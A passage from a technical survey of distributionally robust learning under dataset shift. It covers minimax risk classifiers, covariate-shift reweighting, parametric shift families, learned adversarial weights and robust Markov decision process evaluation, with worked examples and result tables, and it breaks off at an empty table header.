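If the intervals contain all the true averages with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's error rate is below the computed bound with at least that probability. A second convex problem gives a lower bound that holds at the same time.

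A further guarantee compares the classifier's error rate with R, the bound the analyst would get if she knew every average exactly. Let μ* be the coefficients that attain R. With the same probability, the error rate is at most R plus twice the sum of λᵢ|μᵢ*|. The half-widths λᵢ shrink like 1/√n, so four times as much data halves this gap, regardless of the number of input variables. In comparable guarantees for Wasserstein balls, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/d) for d input variables. In the clinic, R is 0.12, so data from more patients can bring the bound down towards 0.12 but not below it.

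The bound also degrades gradually if the true distribution lies outside the set. If the true averages are tᵢ, then

error rate ≤ computed bound + sum of (|tᵢ − τᵢ| − λᵢ)·|μᵢ|,

where μ now holds the trained coefficients. Suppose the clinic trains on 10,000 patients and a second clinic installs the classifier. There the test is right for only 70% of patients, and the second average is unchanged. The correction is (0.10 − 0.015) + (0 − 0.030) ≈ 0.056, which raises the bound from 0.164 to 0.22. In this example 0.22 is also the classifier's actual error rate at the second clinic. The coefficients therefore show how much a change in each average could cost, but the first clinic's records cannot show how much the averages will change.

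All of this applies to a classifier that may choose labels at random. Most users want a deterministic one that always picks the most probable label. When that label is wrong, the random rule gave the correct label a probability of at most one half, so it errs at least half the time. The deterministic rule's error rate is therefore at most twice the random rule's. The analyst can often get a tighter bound by solving another convex problem for the deterministic rule directly.

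In practice the deterministic rule tends to be more accurate, even though its guarantee is weaker. Mazuelas and colleagues compared both rules with a tuned support vector machine on ten public datasets. The deterministic rule's error rate was within one percentage point of the support vector machine's on all ten, and lower than the random rule's on nine. The computed bounds differed from the error rates by about 5 percentage points for the random rule and 10 for the deterministic one.

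Those differences are not directly comparable with the mostly uninformative guarantees that Frogner and colleagues got from Wasserstein balls alone, because the intervals extended only 0.3 standard errors on either side of each estimate. If the estimate is roughly normal, an interval that narrow contains the true average about 24% of the time, and the set required hundreds of averages to lie inside their intervals at once. The reported values are therefore estimates of the error rate, with no stated confidence. To get a guarantee, the analyst can train with narrow intervals and then add (valid width − training width)·|μᵢ| to the bound for each feature. On two larger datasets, with 1,000 training cases each, bounds at 95% confidence were higher but still informative.

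### More features, more averages to estimate

With perfectly known averages, an additional feature never raises the bound. With estimated averages, adding a feature has two drawbacks. Every interval must widen slightly so that all of them still hold simultaneously, and a feature with a non-zero coefficient adds λᵢ|μᵢ| to the bound. The widening is small because the widths grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 100 features to 1,000 widens each interval by about 13%. The L1 penalty controls the added term by dropping any feature that lowers the worst-case error by less than its uncertainty adds, as it did with the drug in the smaller sample.

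The widths above apply when the analyst chooses the features before seeing the data. If she chooses them afterwards, the intervals must allow for every feature she might have picked. Mazuelas and colleagues also prove that the error rate approaches the lowest achievable by any rule if the features are drawn at random from a rich enough family. The result also requires the number of features to grow no faster than some power of n and the widths to shrink to zero more slowly than √(log n/n).

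In genomics, tens of thousands of features may describe fewer than 100 patients. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2023) uses the penalty's tendency to discard features to speed up training. The algorithm starts with a few features and finds the worst-case distribution for them. It then adds the features whose averages under that distribution are furthest outside their intervals, and repeats. The worst-case error falls at each step towards its value for the full list. However, the half-widths are one standard error regardless of how many features are on the list, so the worst-case error doesn't account for the added uncertainty of estimating so many averages at once.

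Having many classes causes a different difficulty, because φ(μ) is a maximum over all non-empty sets of labels. Ten classes have 1,023 such sets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. For a set of a given size, though, the maximum comes from the labels with the highest scores, so sorting the labels by score is enough. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, combine this shortcut with an algorithm that adds features and constraints as needed. Stopping the algorithm early can leave the computed bound too low, but by no more than the largest remaining constraint violation. The threshold for this violation was 0.01 in the experiments.

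| Dataset | Classes | Earlier subgradient method (seconds) | New algorithm (seconds) | Error rate | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar (telescope signals) | 2 | 250 | 7 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Yearbook (portraits) | 2 | 620 | 38 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 180,000 | 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 120,000 | 4,200 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | no solution | 97,000 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

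The last two columns are for the new algorithm. On CIFAR-10 the earlier method still had an error rate of 0.90 when it stopped, no better than guessing among ten classes. The bound is useful for the pulsar data, where always guessing the majority class would give an error rate of 0.09. On the image datasets the bound is far above the actual error rate, likely in part because every interval had a half-width of 0.01 standard deviations. That is about 1.2 standard errors for the pulsar data but more than 2 for CIFAR-10, which also has many more averages to estimate. The error rates are also for the deterministic rule, and the computed bound does not strictly apply to that rule.

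### Weights on source and target cases

So far the intervals have allowed for sampling error. Under covariate shift, the analyst needs target averages and estimates them by reweighting source cases. If a few of those cases have very large density ratios w(x), they dominate the estimates and λ has to be large. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid this by changing which target average they estimate as well as reweighting the source cases.

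They give each target input a weight α(x) and each source input a weight β(x) = w(x)·α(x). Since the outcome given the input is the same in both distributions,

E_P[α(x)·Φ(x, y)] = E_Q[β(x)·Φ(x, y)].

The uncertainty set contains the distributions that share the target's input distribution, known from unlabelled cases, and whose α-weighted feature averages lie within λ of the β-weighted source averages. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary reweighting. Alternatively, one can choose a cap C and set β to the smaller of w and C, and α to the smaller of C/w and 1. Capping only the source weights would bias the estimate, but lowering the target weights to match keeps it unbiased.

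Suppose a group makes up 2% of source patients and 40% of target patients, so its density ratio is 20. With C = 4, its source weight is 4 and its target weight is 0.2. The group's weighted source and target shares still match, because 4 × 0.02 = 0.2 × 0.40. The worst-case error of an estimated average is proportional to the largest source weight, so this error falls by a factor of five, as it would with 25 times as many source patients. The average squared weight, which is closer to the actual variance, falls by a factor of about 12.

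The drawback is less information about that group. All its features shrink to a fifth of their size, so the classifier's predicted probabilities for these patients stay closer to 50%. In the paper's guarantee, the larger effective sample size reduces only the part of the bound that comes from estimation. The part that would remain with perfectly known averages also depends on α, and it approaches the error rate of guessing as the weights approach zero. Another advantage over reweighting is that the method allows inputs that never occur in the source, which get a target weight of zero.

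The density ratio is unknown in most applications, so Segovia-Martín and colleagues estimate both sets of weights by making the weighted averages of many functions of the inputs agree between the two samples. This extends kernel mean matching, an older method that weights only the source. A parameter D sets the cap at 1/√D times the largest density ratio, and they choose the D with the lowest computed worst-case error. They also use the narrowest intervals that leave at least one candidate in the set. This is a reasonable way to tune a classifier, but the true distribution may well be outside such a set, so the computed worst-case error is again not a guarantee.

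Their 2023 experiments covered 21 shifts. For 16, they sampled source and target cases with opposite biases from four standard datasets. In the other five, the task was to tell apart two newsgroup topics, with source and target posts from different times. The table gives percentage error rates for six of the shifts.

| Shift | Ordinary reweighting | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting, D = 1 | Double weighting, D chosen |
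|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors, first feature | 55 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Haberman (cancer survival), first feature | 48 | 34 | 39 | 28 |
| Haberman, third feature | 33 | 42 | 46 | 35 |
| Ringnorm (simulated), main component | 32 | 28 | 30 | 27 |
| Newsgroups, computing or talk | 37 | 34 | 17 | 11 |
| Newsgroups, recreation or science | 43 | 41 | 19 | 17 |

Double weighting had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, in 17 of the 21 shifts. In the other four, a simpler method that caps the source weights at 2 was better by at most two percentage points. The largest gains were on the newsgroups, but most of them already appear at D = 1, where every target weight is 1 and double weighting has no effect. Those gains must come from some other difference, such as the way the method trains its classifier. The Haberman data give better evidence that the weights themselves help, because the method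 does worse than kernel mean matching there at D = 1 and better at larger D.

### Averages that drift over time

Many shifts are gradual. Patterns in flight delays, for example, change slightly from one period to the next. *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano, 2025) treats each period as a separate classification task and assumes that each feature average takes a random step between periods, with mean zero and expected square d. This assumption about the speed of change is the side information. It allows data from earlier periods to narrow the intervals for a new one, by an amount that depends on how fast each average moves.

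Let s be the squared standard error of an average computed from the new period's cases alone, and s₀ that of the estimate carried over from earlier periods. The best combined estimate gives the new average a weight of

(s₀ + d)/(s + s₀ + d),

and its own squared standard error is s times this weight. This is a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, applied to each feature separately.

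In the rapid test example, if 80 of this month's 100 patients had a correct result, then s = 0.8 × 0.2/100 = 0.0016. If s₀ = 0.0006 and d = 0.0002, the new average gets a weight of one third, and the combined estimate is as precise as one from 300 patients. For the following month, before any labels arrive, the analyst keeps the same estimate but adds d to its squared standard error to allow for another month of drift. This raises the standard error from 0.023 to 0.027 and widens the interval.

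The benefit depends on nd, where n is the number of cases in each period. If the feature variances are at most 1 and nd is below 1/j², the effective sample size in period j is at least n(1 + (j − 1)/3), so it grows with the number of periods. If nd is above 1, the guaranteed size is only n(1 + 1/(3nd)), because earlier data go out of date too quickly.

Álvarez and colleagues found that feature averages were strongly correlated from one task to the next in data on flight delays and on faces of different ages, which is more consistent with a random walk than with independent tasks. They tested the error bounds only on simulated data, in which the boundary between two classes rotated by five degrees per task and each task had ten cases. The bounds stayed close to the true error rates. But the researchers had set the intervals' half-widths to 0.7 standard errors after inspecting results on simulated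 data, so the test is weak evidence of how the bounds would do elsewhere.

A steady trend violates the assumption that steps average zero, so an extended version of the filter also tracks how fast each average is changing. Neither version can predict a sudden break, such as a switch to a new model of the rapid test. After such a switch, the intervals would stay centred on the old test's accuracy until enough patients tested with the new one had been diagnosed.

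## Low-dimensional families of shifts: testing a model against changes one can name

An analyst sometimes knows which part of the data-generating process will change, even if she has no data on the change. For example, a hospital may be about to revise its rules for ordering a lab test while its patients and their illnesses stay the same. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) builds the uncertainty set from this kind of knowledge. The user names the mechanism that may change, describes the change with a few parameters, and lets them vary within a small region. The method then uses only source data to search that region for the shift that most increases the loss of an already trained model.

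In the two-hospital example, suppose only the share t of patients over 65 can change. The model's error rate is then 0.10 + 0.20t. If the analyst believes t is between 0.1 and 0.4, the error rate is between 0.12 and 0.18. This range is narrow because the family has a single unknown.

### Shifting one mechanism

Let W be the variable whose mechanism may change, such as whether a doctor orders the test, and let Z be the variables that W depends on, such as the patient's age and illness. Thams and colleagues assume that the distribution of W given Z belongs to a *conditional exponential family*:

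Q(W | Z) = g(W)·exp(η(Z)·T(W) − h(η(Z))).

Here g is a fixed baseline, and h makes the probabilities sum to one. T(W) is the *sufficient statistic*, the function of W whose average rises or falls with η(Z). For a yes-or-no variable, T(W) is W and η(Z) is the log-odds of "yes", so the assumption imposes no restriction. Normal, Poisson and gamma distributions also have this form.

A shift replaces η(Z) with η(Z) + s(Z; δ) and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The function s is zero when δ is zero. If s = δ, the log-odds of a test change by δ for all patients. If s = δ₀ + δ₁Y, where Y is 1 for ill patients, the log-odds for ill patients change by a further δ₁.

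A one-unit increase in log-odds raises a rate of 50% to about 73%, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 to only about 2.7 in 10,000. The same limit on δ can therefore be reasonable for both common and rare events. For a uniform shift, users who find log-odds unintuitive can instead choose an overall testing rate and solve for δ, because each achievable rate corresponds to exactly one δ.

### Approximating the loss near the source

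Each δ implies a density ratio, so the analyst could estimate the loss under any shift by reweighting source cases. But large ratios make the estimate noisy, and finding the worst δ this way is generally a hard non-convex problem. Thams and colleagues instead use a second-order approximation around δ = 0.

With one parameter and no conditioning variables, the density ratio is

w_δ = exp(δT − K(δ)), where K(δ) = log E_Q[exp(δT)].

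The derivative of K is E_δ[T], the average of T under the shifted distribution, so the derivative of w_δ is w_δ·(T − E_δ[T]). Writing L(δ) = E_Q[w_δ·ℓ] for the expected loss and differentiating gives

L′(δ) = E_δ[ℓ·(T − E_δ[T])] = cov_δ(ℓ, T).

Differentiating again has two effects. The change in the weights contributes E_δ[ℓ·(T − E_δ[T])²]. The change in E_δ[T], whose derivative is the variance of T, subtracts E_δ[ℓ]·var_δ(T). Together they give

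L″(δ) = E_δ[(ℓ − E_δ[ℓ])·(T − E_δ[T])²].

At δ = 0 both derivatives are ordinary source averages, so the approximation needs no density ratios:

L(δ) ≈ E_Q[ℓ] + δ·cov(ℓ, T) + ½δ²·E_Q[(ℓ − E_Q[ℓ])·(T − E_Q[T])²].

When the mechanism depends on Z, the analyst computes the covariances among cases with the same Z and averages them. In practice, she fits one regression to predict the loss from Z and another to predict T(W) from Z, then computes the covariances from the residuals.

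For the age mix, T is x, and its covariance with the loss is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second derivative is zero, because (x − 0.5)² is 0.25 for everyone. The approximation is therefore 0.20 + 0.05δ.

| Share over 65 | δ | True error rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.120 | 0.090 |

By Taylor's theorem, the approximation would be exact if its second derivative were taken at the right point between 0 and δ instead of at 0. Its error is therefore at most ½δ² times the largest change in the second derivative as the parameter moves from 0 to δ. Thams and colleagues prove a bound of this form. With several parameters, it measures the change in the matrix of second derivatives by its largest absolute eigenvalue. For t = 0.1, the bound is about 0.05 and the actual error is 0.03. To compute this bound, an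 analyst with only source data would have to estimate the second derivative under shifted distributions, which requires the reweighting she wanted to avoid.

The approximation gives a less noisy estimate than reweighting. Suppose the shift moves the mean of a standard normal input by two standard deviations, and the loss equals the input. With n source cases, the variance is about 924/n for the reweighted estimate and 81/n for the approximation. The ratios used for reweighting are usually less extreme for yes-or-no variables. In a simulation of test ordering, reweighting stayed close to the true loss under shifts large enough to make the approximation inaccurate.

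### Searching a ball of shifts

With several parameters, the first derivatives form a vector G and the second derivatives a matrix H. The task is to maximise G·δ + ½δᵀHδ over all δ of length at most r. If H is zero, the worst δ points in the direction of G and raises the loss by r times the length of G. Otherwise the loss may curve upwards in some directions, and a simple hill-climbing search may stop at a local maximum.

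This is the *trust region problem*, which can be solved exactly and efficiently. The worst δ satisfies (μI − H)δ = G, where I is the identity matrix and μ is a dual multiplier large enough that μI − H has no negative eigenvalues. Increasing μ shortens δ, so except in some special cases, solving the problem only requires adjusting μ until δ has length r.

A ball extends equally far in opposite directions, so one that includes an age share of 0.1 must also include 0.9, where the error rate is 0.28. The method works with any single quadratic constraint, so an analyst who expects younger patients can move the region off-centre to exclude most of the targets with older patients.

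### A change in who gets tested

Thams and colleagues illustrate the choice of region with a simulated clinic. Half of the patients are ill, and doctors order a lab test for 73% of ill patients and 27% of healthy ones. The model predicts that untested patients are healthy. For tested patients, it uses both the result and the fact that doctors mostly test ill people, so a new testing policy can make its predictions less accurate.

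One approach looks for the worst subpopulation within each group of patients, constrained only by a limit on the density ratio. If the limit is above about 3.7, the worst case is a clinic that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones, which no real clinic would do. With a parametric family, a user who finds the worst case implausible can narrow the region.

| Allowed changes in testing | Healthy patients tested in the worst case | Ill patients tested in the worst case | Accuracy |
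|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Any | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, with δ₁ = 0 | 11% | 49% | 69% |

The last row allows the overall testing rate to fall by at most 20 percentage points, with the same change in log-odds for everyone. A doctor can judge whether that is realistic much more easily than she can judge a chi-square radius. But the procedure also lets a developer keep narrowing the region until the accuracy looks acceptable. It would be safer to set the limits on testing rates before seeing any results.

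### Shifts in simulated faces

In their main experiment, Thams and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts gender from a photograph. They used an image generator trained on the CelebA face dataset to produce faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness, lipstick or glasses, so they could generate new images under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy. The shifts changed the frequencies of eight attributes, each conditional on other attributes such as age and gender, and had 31 parameters in total. They ran the search twice on each of 100 samples of 1,000 images, once with the approximation and once by maximising the reweighted loss.

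The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. At r = 2, the shifts found with the approximation lowered it to 87.4% on average, and those found by reweighting lowered it to 88.9%. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 samples and took 0.01 seconds per search, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting. The table gives average accuracies in per cent for r = 2 and for larger regions.

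| Radius r | Shift found by approximation: true accuracy | Estimate by approximation | Estimate by reweighting | Shift found by reweighting: true accuracy | Estimate by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 67.0 |
| 6 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 46.3 |
| 8 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 13.0 |

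Reweighting predicts accuracy well for shifts found with the approximation, but very badly for shifts found by reweighting itself, because a search over noisy estimates tends to pick a δ for which the noise inflates the estimated loss. The best procedure in this experiment was to find the shift with the approximation and then evaluate it by reweighting, which was off by no more than about two percentage points.

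At r = 8 and r = 10, reweighting found more harmful shifts than the approximation did. The approximate search therefore shows that a harmful shift exists, but there may be a worse one in the same region, so its result is not a worst-case bound like those in the earlier sections.

The shift itself can suggest which features a model relies on. In a typical run at r = 2, the largest changes raised the share of bald older women from 5% to 11% and lowered the share of bald young men from 38% to 21%. Fewer women wore lipstick. This suggests that the classifier uses baldness and lipstick to predict gender, so a developer could collect more images of bald women.

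### Changes outside the family

Thams and colleagues warn that their method can create "false confidence". If the user's family of shifts omits an important real change, the computed worst case will be too optimistic. In the two-hospital example, the range of 0.12 to 0.18 does not allow for any change in the model's error rate within an age group. The face experiment could not test for this problem, because the researchers generated the shifted images from the same family that they searched. The method also requires data on the variables whose mechanisms change, so it can vary how many people wear glasses but not how a new camera renders them.

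Data from several environments do not necessarily identify the best robust model. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models with additive shifts. If the target can shift in directions in which the training environments do not differ, the training data only narrow the best robust model down to a set of candidates.

With unlabelled target cases, an analyst can try to estimate δ instead of searching for its worst value. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) does this for families that can change both the inputs and how the outcome depends on them. The method picks the δ whose implied input distribution best matches the target's. This can fail even if the family contains the true shift, because different values of δ can imply the same input distribution.

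Choi built prediction sets by using the estimated shift to weight the labelled cases and, in a second version, to adjust the model's predictions as well. In a simulated regression where the assumed family of shifts was correct and the inputs were informative about the change in outcomes, the adjustment made the sets about 30% shorter and kept coverage near its nominal level. When the inputs contained little such information, it reduced coverage substantially. It did not consistently help on real data, and Choi considers it an open problem to decide, without target labels, when to use it. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses a similar family, with separate coefficients for each label, to estimate target averages and a classifier's ROC curve.

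### A neural network as the adversary

If nobody can name the likely changes, a neural network can search for them. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) train a classifier together with an adversary, a second network that gives each case a score f(x, y). Each case's loss is weighted by a density ratio proportional to exp(f(x, y)). Training adjusts the classifier to lower the weighted loss and the adversary to raise it.

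Three techniques make this workable. The algorithm rescales the weights within each small batch of training cases so that they sum to one. A penalty discourages weights that are far from equal. The algorithm also updates both networks one step at a time, so it never fully solves the adversary's optimization problem. An earlier paper, *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), used a generative model of the data as the adversary and suggested modelling the ratio directly as future work.

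Michel and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group in each test set. The table gives these accuracies, in per cent, for their method, ordinary training, a method that uses a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a method that is given the groups during training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Divergence ball | Learned ratio | Groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedSST (sentiment) | 2.2 | 28.1 | 50.7 | 67.7 |
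| FDCL18 (abusive tweets) | 19.6 | 17.5 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Waterbirds | 68.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 40.3 | 43.3 | 55.8 | 89.2 |

The gains are large on the text datasets and on CelebA, but the gain on Waterbirds is within the variation between runs. The gains come with a drop in average accuracy, from 95.1% to 86.6% on BiasedSST.

The learned ratio probably does better because a network can pick out a recognisable group more easily than the scattered mislabelled cases that get large weights in a divergence ball. When Michel and colleagues replaced 10% of the BiasedSST training labels with random ones, average accuracy fell by about 20 points with divergence-based methods and by about 5 with the learned ratio.

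A large enough network could still single out those errors, though simultaneous training seems to help prevent this. In a small simulation, letting the adversary take extra steps reduced the classifier's accuracy on the worst group, especially with larger adversaries. The uncertainty set therefore depends partly on the training procedure, and the method produces a more robust classifier but does not bound the classifier's loss.

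*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) return to generative models, using them to define uncertainty sets that include new kinds of cases but exclude the unrealistic ones that a Wasserstein ball allows.

### A parametric centre for a ball

A parametric family can also supply the centre of a ball of distributions, which then includes distributions outside the family. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022) fit such a family to the data and choose the decision with the lowest worst-case loss in a ball around the fitted distribution (*Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*).

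Suppose a Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains the true distribution, and the chosen decision minimises the worst-case loss over that ball. Its true loss is at most its worst-case loss, which is at most the worst-case loss of the truly best decision. Any two distributions in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so the best decision's worst-case loss exceeds its true loss by at most 2εV, where V is the steepest rate at which the best decision's loss changes between cases. The chosen decision's true loss is therefore at most 2εV higher than the best decision's.

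The guarantee depends on how small ε can be. A ball centered on the raw sample needs a radius that shrinks like n^(−1/D), for D variables, to reliably contain the true distribution. A ball centered on a fitted model can have a radius equal to the model error plus a term like √(c/n), where c grows with the number of parameters. The model error is zero if the family contains the true distribution.

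If D = 10, c = 10, the model error is 0.3 and we ignore other constants, then with 1,000 cases the radius is 0.50 around the sample and 0.40 around the fitted model. With a million cases, it is 0.25 around the sample but 0.30 around the model, because more data do not reduce the model error. Other guarantees for balls around the sample avoid the dependence on D but depend on how complex the possible losses are.

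Iyengar and colleagues tested the method on investment portfolios, with a penalty for returns below a target. They compared balls centred on past returns with balls centred on fitted normal or beta distributions.

| Assets | Ball around past returns | Ball around a normal model | Ball around a beta model | Beta model without a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Fama–French portfolios | 27.98 | 27.93 | 35.81 | 35.93 |
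| 30 industry portfolios | 195.1 | 62.06 | 34.33 | 35.26 |

With 30 assets, both parametric centres greatly reduced the average penalty. With six assets, the data were sufficient without a model, and the beta model made the result worse. Almost all of the beta model's advantage with 30 assets came from the model itself, since adding the ball changed little (last column).

Under distribution shift, the radius must also cover the distance between source and target, which a parametric centre does not reduce. Iyengar and colleagues also trained models to predict earnings using data from people over 25 and tested them on younger people. Using a parametric centre did slightly better than centring on the raw sample, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though they had tuned both radii on a small sample of the younger group.

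Other kinds of knowledge can reduce the dependence on dimension or the model error. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) assumes a causal model that generates the data from independent noise terms, and obtains a convergence rate that does not depend on the number of variables. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use held-out data to find outcomes whose probability a fitted model overestimates or underestimates. They then move the centre and change the cost of moving probability between outcomes. This can remove the part of the radius that more data alone would not remove. But held-out data from the source can correct only the model's fit to the source.

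## Ratio limits on transitions: bounding the value of a policy

When someone makes a series of decisions, as a doctor does during a patient's hospital stay, a shift at one step also changes which situations arise later. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes such a problem as a process that moves between states. At each step, the decision maker takes an action a in the current state s and earns a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to a next state s′. The *transition kernel* gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the expected total reward from following it. This total often weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

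*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data that a different policy produced, such as judging a new treatment rule from records of what doctors did. Standard methods correct for the difference between the two policies but assume the transition kernel stays the same. If the kernel may change, the source and the target are different kernels.

Suppose a customer pays a company 1 unit in each period and then cancels with probability p. The customer's value V, meaning the expected total payment, satisfies V = 1 + (1 − p)·V, so V = 1/p. With p = 0.1, the value is 10. If the company enters a new market where each transition probability may be between half and twice as large as before, p lies between 0.05 and 0.2 and the value between 5 and 20. If market research then shows that the cancellation rate there is between 0.08 and 0.12, the value is between 8.3 and 12.5.

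### The worst next step, state by state

With many states, the analyst can compute the worst-case value by letting an adversary choose the worst distribution of the next state separately for each state and action:

V(s) = average over the policy's actions of { r(s, a) + γ × smallest allowed average of V(s′) }.

This is the *robust Bellman recursion*. It works because the adversary faces an MDP of its own, with the same states, in which its actions are the allowed next-state distributions (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). From any initial guess for V, each application of the recursion multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, 90 rounds reduce the error to at most 1% of its initial size.

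The method requires a *rectangular* uncertainty set, in which the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in the others. Side information that links states violates this condition. Suppose the customer's periods alternate between summer and winter, and the source cancellation rate is 0.1 in both. The table gives the possible values for a customer who starts in summer.

| Known about the target's cancellation rates | Value |
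|---|---|
| Each is between half and twice the source rate | 5 to 20 |
| The same, but only the winter rate can change | 6.8 to 13.1 |
| Each is between 0.08 and 0.12 | 8.3 to 12.5 |
| Each is between half and twice the source rate, and the two rates average 0.1 | 9.6 to 10.1 |

The first three sets are rectangular, but the fourth is not, because a high rate in winter requires a low one in summer. An analyst using the recursion must ignore the known average and report a range of 5 to 20, even though the average almost completely determines the value.

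With two states she could search over the pairs of rates directly, but in general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which the process moves between towns along a road network and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary tries to make these visits rare, but the probabilities of moving into each town must add up to one, which links the states. The worst-case value reaches a certain minimum only if there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard.

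Some links between states are easier to describe than others. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), all transition probabilities depend on a small number of common factors, so a single cause is not treated as many independent sources of uncertainty. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes certain non-rectangular uncertainty sets as unions of rectangular ones.

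### A ratio limit on every transition

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the target's probability of each next state is between 1/Λ and Λ times the source's. The two-sided formula for hidden selection into treatment then applies to the next state. For a given state and action, the worst-case value is

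r(s, a) + γ × [ (1/Λ) × mean of V(s′) + (1 − 1/Λ) × average of V(s′) over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) share ],

where the mean and the average are under the source kernel. In the subscription example there is no discounting, and with Λ = 2 the worst third of next states includes all the cancellations. Its average value is 0.7V, since 30% of it has value zero. The recursion becomes V = 1 + 0.5 × 0.9V + 0.5 × 0.7V, which gives V = 5 as before.

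The bound is sharp because weights of Λ and 1/Λ attain it, as in the treatment problem. Λ can differ between states and actions, so an analyst who knows that some mechanism will not change can set Λ = 1 there, as in the table's second row, where the summer rate stays fixed.

The same model covers hidden confounding in the source data. It matches Tan's model of hidden selection when there are two actions, but not when there are more. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) derives rectangular bounds from a Tan-style limit, and these can be wider than necessary with more than two actions. Bennett and colleagues limit the transitions directly, which gives sharp bounds for any number of actions.

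### Estimating the bound

The analyst has only a sample of transitions from the source. Even if the policy she is evaluating produced that sample, she cannot simply average the rewards, because the policy would visit different states under the worst-case kernel. Bennett and colleagues fit three components:

- the worst-case value of each state and action
- the quantile that separates the worst next states from the rest
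- the visit ratio, which is how often the policy would visit each state and action under the worst-case kernel, relative to how often they appear in the data

The method fits the value function and the quantile together. It starts from a value of zero everywhere, estimates the quantile of the next state's value, uses regression to predict the right side of the recursion, and repeats. The visit ratios come from the balance condition that visits to each state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other visits.

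Any error in the fitted value at the starting state would pass straight into the bound if that value were reported uncorrected. Their estimator therefore adds a correction, which is the average over the data of the visit ratio times the amount by which the fitted values violate the recursion. Suppose the fitted worst-case value in the subscription example is 6 instead of 5. The right side of the recursion is then 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8, a shortfall of 0.2 per period. Under the worst-case kernel a customer stays for 5 periods on average, so the correction is −1 and the estimate is 5. If the fitted visit ratios implied 4.5 periods, the estimate would be 5.1, so errors of 20% in the value and 10% in the visits would together produce an error of 2%.

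In the general result, which has the same form, the error of the estimated bound is of order 1/√n, plus the product of the errors in the values and the visit ratios, plus the squares of the largest errors in the values and the quantiles. If all the component errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the extra terms become negligible in large samples. This matters because the errors of flexible methods such as neural networks often shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Under the same condition, the estimator is also *efficient*, meaning that no other estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance in large samples. Its distribution is approximately normal, so subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the estimated lower bound gives a 95% confidence limit that accounts for both the shift and the sampling error. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) provides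 a similar basis for inference about robust values that an algorithm learns by gradual updates.

Some errors loosen the lower bound but keep it valid. If the fitted values are correct, wrong quantiles or visit ratios can only lower the estimated bound in large samples. The same is true if the values are wrong only because they solve the recursion with a wrong quantile. Other errors in the values can push the estimate above the true bound, as with the estimate of 5.1 when the true bound is 5.

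### Two experiments with changed dynamics

Bennett and colleagues first tested the estimator on a simulated control problem in which the state drifts between 0 and 5 and rewards are highest near zero. An action pushes the state down but incurs a small penalty. The policy under evaluation acts whenever the state is at least 2, while the policy that produced the data mostly acts when it is at least 1.5. Lower states are always better, so the worst-case kernel has an explicit formula and the researchers could compute the true bounds. They drew ten datasets of 20,000 transitions and used half of each to fit the components. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated worst-case value, on a scale where values lie between 0 and 1.

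| Λ | Fitted values only | Visit ratios only | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
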